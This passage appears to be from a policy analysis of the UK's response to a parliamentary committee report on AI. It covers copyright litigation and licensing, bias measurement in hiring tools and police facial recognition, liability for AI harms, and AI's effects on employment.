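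On 4 November 2025, the judge accepted that an AI model can be an "article" even though it is intangible, but found that this one was not an infringing copy. Sidley's *The UK’s First Copyright vs. AI Decision* explains that she ruled this way because the model's weights did not contain any of Getty's images, and using infringing copies to make something does not turn the result into a copy.

Developers can therefore train a model abroad and then offer it in Britain, provided that it does not contain copies of the works. Some models might not meet this condition. In GEMA v OpenAI, a Munich court found that a language model had memorised song lyrics, and a British claimant with similar evidence might do better than Getty. But the High Court also held that a model is imported only if British users can download it. Many chatbots run on their owners' servers, so a claimant might have to sue over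 the chatbot's output instead.

Getty obtained permission to appeal in December 2025, and the Court of Appeal heard the case in November 2026. Popple and Acton (2026) note that the appeal concerns only secondary infringement. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* states the main limitation in its title. A win for Getty would expose companies that distribute downloadable models in Britain to liability, and would give creators some of the bargaining power that the committee thought they lacked. It would not settle whether training in Britain is lawful, because Getty abandoned that claim.

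British copyright law may burden small British companies most. Many of them fine-tune a foreign model, which means training it further on a specialist dataset, such as medical or legal texts. They often do this work in Britain and cannot easily move it, so they need licences for copying that a large American developer would do in the United States under fair use.

So the committee had little basis for expecting a British settlement for past infringements. Creators have instead obtained some money through the American courts. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over books it had downloaded from pirate sites, although the judge had found that the training itself was fair use. The AI music company Udio signed licences with Universal and Warner after legal disputes with both. These deals support the committee's view that developers pay once delay costs them money.

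### Can licensing work at scale?

Developers say they cannot negotiate with the owners of billions of works, many of whom they cannot identify, and that any single work adds very little value to a model. Creators reply that companies are already signing licences. Both are right, because most of those licences cover a different kind of material from the works in dispute.

Researchers at CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, tracked publicly announced AI licensing deals between March 2023 and February 2025. News publishers accounted for 68% of them, image libraries for 14% and academic publishers for 7%. The UK government lists reported values including about £40 million a year for News Corp's deal with OpenAI, around £4 million a year for smaller news deals, and at least $10 million for a deal with the British academic publisher Taylor & Francis. These sums are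 small compared with the cost of developing frontier models. The Publishers Association cited an estimate that developers spend 0.1% of their budgets on licensing.

Many of these deals give a developer access to archives that it could not otherwise read. They are good evidence that developers will pay for material behind a paywall, but much weaker evidence that they will pay for what they can already download. Reddit, an exception, used to let crawlers collect its users' posts, but it began to require authorisation and then signed major deals with Google and OpenAI. An individual illustrator cannot get a deal this way, because a developer can easily do without her pictures.

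Getty has also changed its approach. In June 2026, while its appeal against Stability was pending, it announced what Gould calls a display agreement with OpenAI. This deal is weak evidence about the price of training data, because permission to display pictures is different from permission to train on them.

Individual creators get less from the licensing market. HarperCollins reportedly offered $5,000 per title for AI training, split equally between author and publisher, and sought each author's consent. Several groups representing creators told ministers that their members could not get licences. Smaller companies have done better in publishing, where 39% of the Independent Publishers' Guild's members said they had licensed content to AI companies or were discussing it. That figure includes members still in talks, so it probably overstates how many had been paid.

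Collective licensing is the most promising way to license works from so many creators. Creators authorise one organisation to license all their works and share out the money, as songwriters do for music played in pubs. British organisations of this kind represented over 600,000 rights holders in 2024–25 and paid them more than £2.5 billion. The Copyright Licensing Agency and two partner bodies are developing a licence for generative AI training, but as of March 2026 there was almost no collective licensing for AI in Britain. The exception was Merlin, which represents independent music companies and had signed deals with AI firms.

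A collective licence would make it easier for developers to pay, but it would not give them a reason to. The record industry's trade body, the BPI, prefers direct deals because it says collective ones earn only a fraction as much. Meta warned that pressure to join collective schemes would make Britain "highly unattractive" to developers. The committee's case for compulsion is strongest here, because an optional licence may attract few buyers while developers can still train for free abroad.

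Britain could get round this by making compliance a condition of selling AI there, wherever the training took place. Ministers worried that companies would delay new models or withdraw from the country. The risk is serious if Britain requires licences for billions of works, but smaller if it only requires disclosure, because companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU already have to meet transparency rules there.

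Disclosure would help settle how much of creators' work developers have used. In a survey by the Independent Society of Musicians, 99% of creators said companies had taken their work without consent. In another, by an organisation that licenses artists' work, 22% said developers had trained on their work and 63% were unsure. Most artists cannot bring a case or negotiate a price if they only suspect that developers have used their work.

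### Unfinished work in late 2026

In March the government chose to work with industry to develop voluntary good practice on disclosure, and said this would inform any future legislation. It also promised work on digital replicas, which are AI imitations of a real person's voice or appearance. Rights in a recording may protect an actor's performance, but British law gives people no general right over their own voice or face. Ministers said they would consider creating one.

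Since then the government has abolished DSIT, the department that led on the March report. On 13 October 2026 Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, wrote to Ian Murray, the minister for creative industries, to ask who was now in charge of AI and copyright (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). She also asked when the consultation on digital replicas, which ministers had planned for the summer, would open, and whether a taskforce on labelling AI-generated content would still report in the autumn. Her other question was when the government would publish its review of how creators can control their works online, including its work on disclosure. She gave Murray until 30 October to reply.

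## Bias, liability and employment

The committee's recommendations on bias, liability and employment deal with AI that organisations use every day, such as to shortlist job applicants or check insurance claims. It wanted developers and deployers to publish figures on bias, the government to explain who is liable when a tool causes harm, and education to prepare workers for AI. The committee came closest to getting what it wanted on liability, where a taskforce supported by the Ministry of Justice published guidance in July 2026.

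Whittaker highlights two measures from the existing work that the government cited in its response to these recommendations. The first is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a public register of AI tools in the public sector. The second is a consultation on AI Management Essentials, guidance to help smaller companies check how they manage AI. People can learn from the register that a tool exists, but neither measure requires a private employer to test a tool before using it.

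### Measuring bias

In paragraph 140 the committee asked the government and regulators to make deployers submit AI tools to "robust, independent testing" before using them. In paragraph 141 it asked for developers and deployers to regularly summarise what they had done about bias in their training data and publish statistics on bias in their tools' outputs, much as companies report their pay gaps.

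Since 2017, British employers with at least 250 staff have had to publish the difference between men's and women's average pay. The economist Jack Blundell found that the rule narrowed the gap by about 1.6 percentage points in the companies it covered, mainly because men's pay grew more slowly. Publishing a figure can therefore change what employers do, though not always in the way the rule's supporters had hoped.

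Bias is harder to report than pay because different ways of measuring it can give different results. In an invented example, a hiring tool assesses 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and shortlists 30% of the men and 21% of the women. The ratio of the two selection rates is 0.7, which is below the 0.8 that an American rule of thumb from 1978 uses as the threshold for possible discrimination. British law has no fixed ratio. The test under the Equality Act 2010 is whether a practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage and, if so, whether the employer can justify it.

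Suppose that 400 of the men and 280 of the women are qualified for the job, and that the tool shortlists only qualified people. It picks 300 men and 210 women, so it misses 25% of the qualified people in each group, and its error rate is the same for both. But if 400 of the women are qualified and the tool still picks 210, it misses 47.5% of qualified women and only 25% of qualified men. The selection rates are the same in both cases, so the difference shows up only in the error rates.

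The error rate also has a weakness, because it depends on someone's judgement of who is qualified. If the employer uses past managers' ratings, and those managers undervalued women, the tool can look accurate while repeating their mistake. The committee asked for statistics on "levels of bias" without choosing a measure, and companies would naturally prefer the one that makes them look best.

### The facial recognition tests

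The committee's main example of independent testing was a 2023 study by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, which the Metropolitan Police had commissioned to test its facial recognition software. The committee did not give the results, which show how much can depend on one software setting.

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist of people the police want to find. The software gives each comparison a similarity score and alerts officers if the score reaches a threshold. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) had about 400 volunteers from different ethnic groups walk past police cameras. At a threshold of 0.6, the software recognised 89% of those on the watchlist. With 10,000 faces on the list, it produced a false match for about one person in 6,000. NPL found no statistically significant difference between ethnic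 groups at 0.6, but at 0.58 and 0.56 the software produced significantly more false matches for Black people.

The result at the 0.6 setting is reassuring but limited, because false matches were so rare that a few hundred volunteers could produce only a handful, too few to rule out a difference between groups. In the year to September 2025, the Met scanned more than three million faces and recorded ten false alerts, eight of them involving Black people. Ten is also a small number, and the ethnic mix of passers-by depends on where the police put their cameras.

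In December 2025, the Home Office published a later NPL test that found much larger differences. It covered different software, which police use to compare images of suspects, such as security camera stills, with photographs in the Police National Database. At a low threshold, the software returned false matches in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. For Black women the figure was 9.9%. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement that showed no significant bias in testing.

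The Guardian reported the same month that police chiefs had raised the threshold in 2024 to reduce the bias, then lowered it again after forces complained. At the higher setting, the share of searches producing a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. Police chiefs accepted more false matches, which mostly affected Asian and Black people, to get more leads, and the public did not know. This is the best evidence for the committee's disclosure proposal. Independent testing found the problem but did not stop the police from using the lower threshold.

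### Is existing law enough?

Ministers have argued that existing law is largely adequate to deal with bias in AI. The Equality Act applies whether a person or software makes a decision, and data protection law requires organisations to use personal data fairly. In a 2024 Commons exchange recorded on Parallel Parliament, a minister said that regulators were "already taking action" on bias in AI. An MP replied that the Institute for the Future of Work, a research charity, had found that audits of recruitment tools are often inadequate to ensure compliance with equality law.

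A rejected applicant sees only her own rejection. To show that a tool disadvantages women, she needs the shortlisting rates for all applicants, which the employer holds. She may not know that the employer used AI. Lawyers at the data rights agency AWO concluded that the Equality Act and data protection law often fail to protect people from harm by AI or give them an effective way to seek redress, Computer Weekly reported. Regulators could investigate on her behalf, but at least 13 have some responsibility for AI. They told MPs and peers in February 2026 that they needed more funding and closer cooperation, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*.

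Disclosure has problems too. An employer could improve its published ratio by shortlisting more women and then rejecting them at interview. A small company may have so few disabled applicants that one decision changes the percentage sharply. Some applicants will also not say whether they are disabled.

The government already faces these problems in its plan to extend pay gap reporting to ethnicity and disability. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Minister for Equalities and Minister for Social Security and disability* (2026) summarises the plan. As well as the pay gaps, employers with at least 250 staff would publish how many staff had declared their ethnicity or disability, and what they would do about any gaps. A similar rule for AI could start with large employers and require them to publish selection rates and error rates. These figures would give applicants and regulators a reason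 to look further, though they would not prove discrimination.

### Human review

The committee also said in paragraph 161 that trained humans should "always" review algorithmic decisions that could affect someone's rights, such as those on insurance or recruitment, and that those affected should be able to challenge them. But it warned in its summary that a "human in the loop" may be no match for a powerful and complex model.

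The two statements are compatible if the reviewer's job is limited. A recruiter can read a rejected application and notice that the software has mistaken maternity leave for a dismissal. She cannot tell from one application that the tool shortlists, say, 30% of men and 21% of women. Finding that pattern takes statistical testing. She also may not be able to work out why the tool ranked one candidate above another. The committee recommended both testing and review, but never explained which errors each should catch.

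In paragraph 161, the committee wanted a person to check every important decision made entirely by software. The law has since moved away from this. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the restrictions on such decisions, although tighter rules remain for sensitive information such as health data. Organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them obtain human intervention, but many people will get a human reviewer only if they ask for one.

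The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers, wants stronger protection. It said in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that the mere presence of a human does not amount to meaningful involvement. That standard is sensible, because an employee who approves hundreds of recommendations a day, with neither the time nor the authority to reject one, adds very little protection.

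### Who pays when AI causes harm

The committee said that nobody who uses AI to inflict harm should escape the consequences, "whether they are a developer, deployer, or intermediary". In paragraph 189 it asked the government and regulators to publish guidance on how existing law allocates liability, and to settle liability by statute "where appropriate".

The principle does not determine who pays. Suppose an insurer uses a software company's tool to detect fraudulent claims, and the tool flags a genuine claim for a burst pipe. An employee of the insurer rejects the claim without reading the file, and the customer has to pay £8,000 for repairs herself. She can claim from the insurer under her contract with it. The insurer then asks the software company for the money, but the contract between the two companies requires the insurer to check every flag and limits the software company's liability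 to £2,000. The insurer therefore bears at least £6,000.

The insurer and the software company each made a mistake. The committee's principle is consistent with either one paying the whole bill, or with the two splitting it in any proportion. In practice, who pays depends on their contract, which the company with more bargaining power will probably have written.

The case becomes harder if the insurer passes the fraud flag to a bank, which refuses the customer a loan. She has no contract with the software company. If she sues it for negligence, she must show that it owed her a duty of care, that it fell below a reasonable standard, and that this caused her loss. Courts are generally reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses. She may also struggle to prove why the tool flagged her claim. She might have a claim under data protection law over the inaccurate information,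 but she would still have to work out which company to sue.

The Law Commission, the independent body that recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, described this problem in its July 2025 discussion paper, *AI and the Law*. It warned of situations in which "no natural or legal person is liable" for harm that an AI system causes, according to PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*. The paper also covers causation, the opacity of models and whether AI systems should have legal personality, which would let people sue the system itself. The commission meant it to start discussion and help identify which laws most need reform.

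On 7 July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published the guidance that the committee had requested (Fountain Court, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). The taskforce is a group of legal experts chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of the most senior judges in England and Wales. It concluded that English law can already resolve most disputes over AI. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, contracts will usually allocate liability, and negligence will provide the main framework where there is no contract.

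Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that the taskforce also said developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harm further down the supply chain that they could not have foreseen. Professionals such as doctors and accountants may be liable for using AI negligently, but also for failing to use it when a competent colleague would have.

This is roughly the guidance the committee asked for, although it came more than two years later and does not bind the courts, as Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes. The Law Gazette reported that the taskforce also acknowledged that gaps may emerge where claimants cannot prove that an autonomous system caused their loss. Such gaps could matter more to the refused borrower than the general conclusion.

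One way to help claimants is to change who has to prove what. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective products that cause injury or certain property damage, so the victim need not prove negligence. But the Act covers physical products, according to Pinsent Masons, and the Law Commission is reviewing whether to extend it to software. The Commission's *Product liability* proposes, among other changes, restarting the time limit for claims when a producer substantially modifies a product. This matters for software because an update can introduce a defect years after the sale.

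The EU has already gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive, which takes effect on 9 December 2026. Freshfields explains that the directive covers standalone software and in some cases presumes that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, unless the producer proves otherwise. A similar British law would help someone injured by faulty medical software but probably not the borrower, because strict liability under the 1987 Act does not extend to purely financial losses.

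In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published in September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are worse placed to prevent harm. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

The taskforce explained how courts would apply existing law, and the joint committee objected to the results, so the two do not really contradict each other. For example, an English court could easily enforce the £2,000 limit in the insurance contract, and the joint committee would regard that as the problem. The taskforce's confidence in existing law is therefore not a reason to leave it unchanged.

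The joint committee proposed requiring everyone in the supply chain to carry out due diligence on high-risk systems, with duties that depend on their role and the seriousness of the risk. It suggested the EU's AI Act as a starting point, according to Rijo (2026) in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*. In the insurance example, the software company might have to test how often its tool flags genuine claims, while the insurer would have to train its staff to check the flags. These checks could prevent some mistakes, but a law would still have to state whether a company that neglected its duty must compensate the customer, and whether a contract could limit the amount.

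Two months later, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also called for change. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists inadequate liability and redress as one of ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. The possible remedies it lists include a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. The committee presented this as a way to encourage the use of AI, arguing that people and businesses will not adopt a technology they don't trust. The argument is plausible, particularly for deployers. A small insurer, for example, may hesitate to buy a tool if the contract leaves it to pay for the developer's mistakes.

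### Education, rights and the direction of technology

The committee called education the "primary tool" for dealing with AI's effects on employment. It wanted preparation to begin in the classroom and adult training schemes such as Skills Bootcamps to be given more priority. In paragraph 194 it asked the government to explain how workers whose jobs were at risk could retrain. It also asked for a review of AI's consequences for skills and employment, modelled on Matthew Taylor's 2017 review of modern working practices. Ministers had commissioned Taylor to examine work in the gig economy, among other things, and some of his proposals became law.

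The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, whom the committee quoted, argue that technology has no single inevitable path and that policy should steer AI towards "enhancing what all workers can do". They reject the assumption, implicit in relying on education, that the technology is settled and workers must adapt to it. In a 2023 paper with David Autor, they proposed equalising taxes on employing people and on owning equipment and algorithms. If hiring a person attracts more tax than buying software, a company may automate a job even when the software is no better at it. The committee quoted the economists' question about which policies would put AI on the right path, but did not recommend any such policies.

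The government has since moved in the opposite direction on tax. In April 2025 it raised employers' National Insurance, a tax on wages, from 13.8% to 15%. The aim was to raise revenue, but the change made employing people more expensive relative to using software.

In April 2024, a month before the committee's report, the Trades Union Congress published a draft bill that would require employers to consult workers before introducing high-risk AI and give workers the right to an explanation and a human review of important decisions. The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard that employers' AI systems had flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, which training would not protect them from. The case for such rights therefore does not depend on forecasts of mass unemployment.

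No review on the Taylor model appears to have taken place. In January 2026 the government instead set up an AI and the Future of Work Unit to monitor AI's effects on jobs, and set a target of training 10 million workers in basic AI skills by 2030. MPs also held an inquiry, and the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) records its final session with ministers in July. The inquiry covered some of the same issues as such a review would, but ministers are more likely to act on a review they commissioned themselves.

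Teaching people to use AI is also different from retraining those who lose their jobs to it. In the UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026), ministers said they wanted Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country and promised to support people through the changes. Faster adoption will give workers less time to change careers.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cited OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4–1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth over the next decade. But employers could use higher productivity either to increase output with the same workforce or to maintain output with fewer workers.

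There is some evidence that employers are already hiring fewer people. McKinsey found that job adverts in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 38% between spring 2022 and spring 2025, compared with 21% in the least exposed. In a Morgan Stanley survey reported in January 2026, British companies said AI had led to a net 8% cut in jobs over the previous year. The survey covered only companies that had used AI for at least a year, in five industries, so the figure does not apply to the whole economy. Companies may also prefer to blame redundancies on AI rather than on weak sales.

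Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, compared British companies by how much of their staff's work language models can do. Between 2021 and 2025, employment at the highly exposed companies fell by 4.5% relative to the others, and junior employment fell by 5.8%. This comparison removes the effect of a general slowdown, but not of problems specific to exposed industries. Technology and professional services, for example, may have suffered more than other sectors from higher interest rates.

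If the decline among junior staff is mainly due to AI, education will be a weaker remedy than the committee hoped. Many people learn a profession by doing its simpler tasks, which are often the easiest to automate. A graduate who takes a course in using AI may still find that companies have stopped recruiting for the junior job where she would have learned the rest of the profession.
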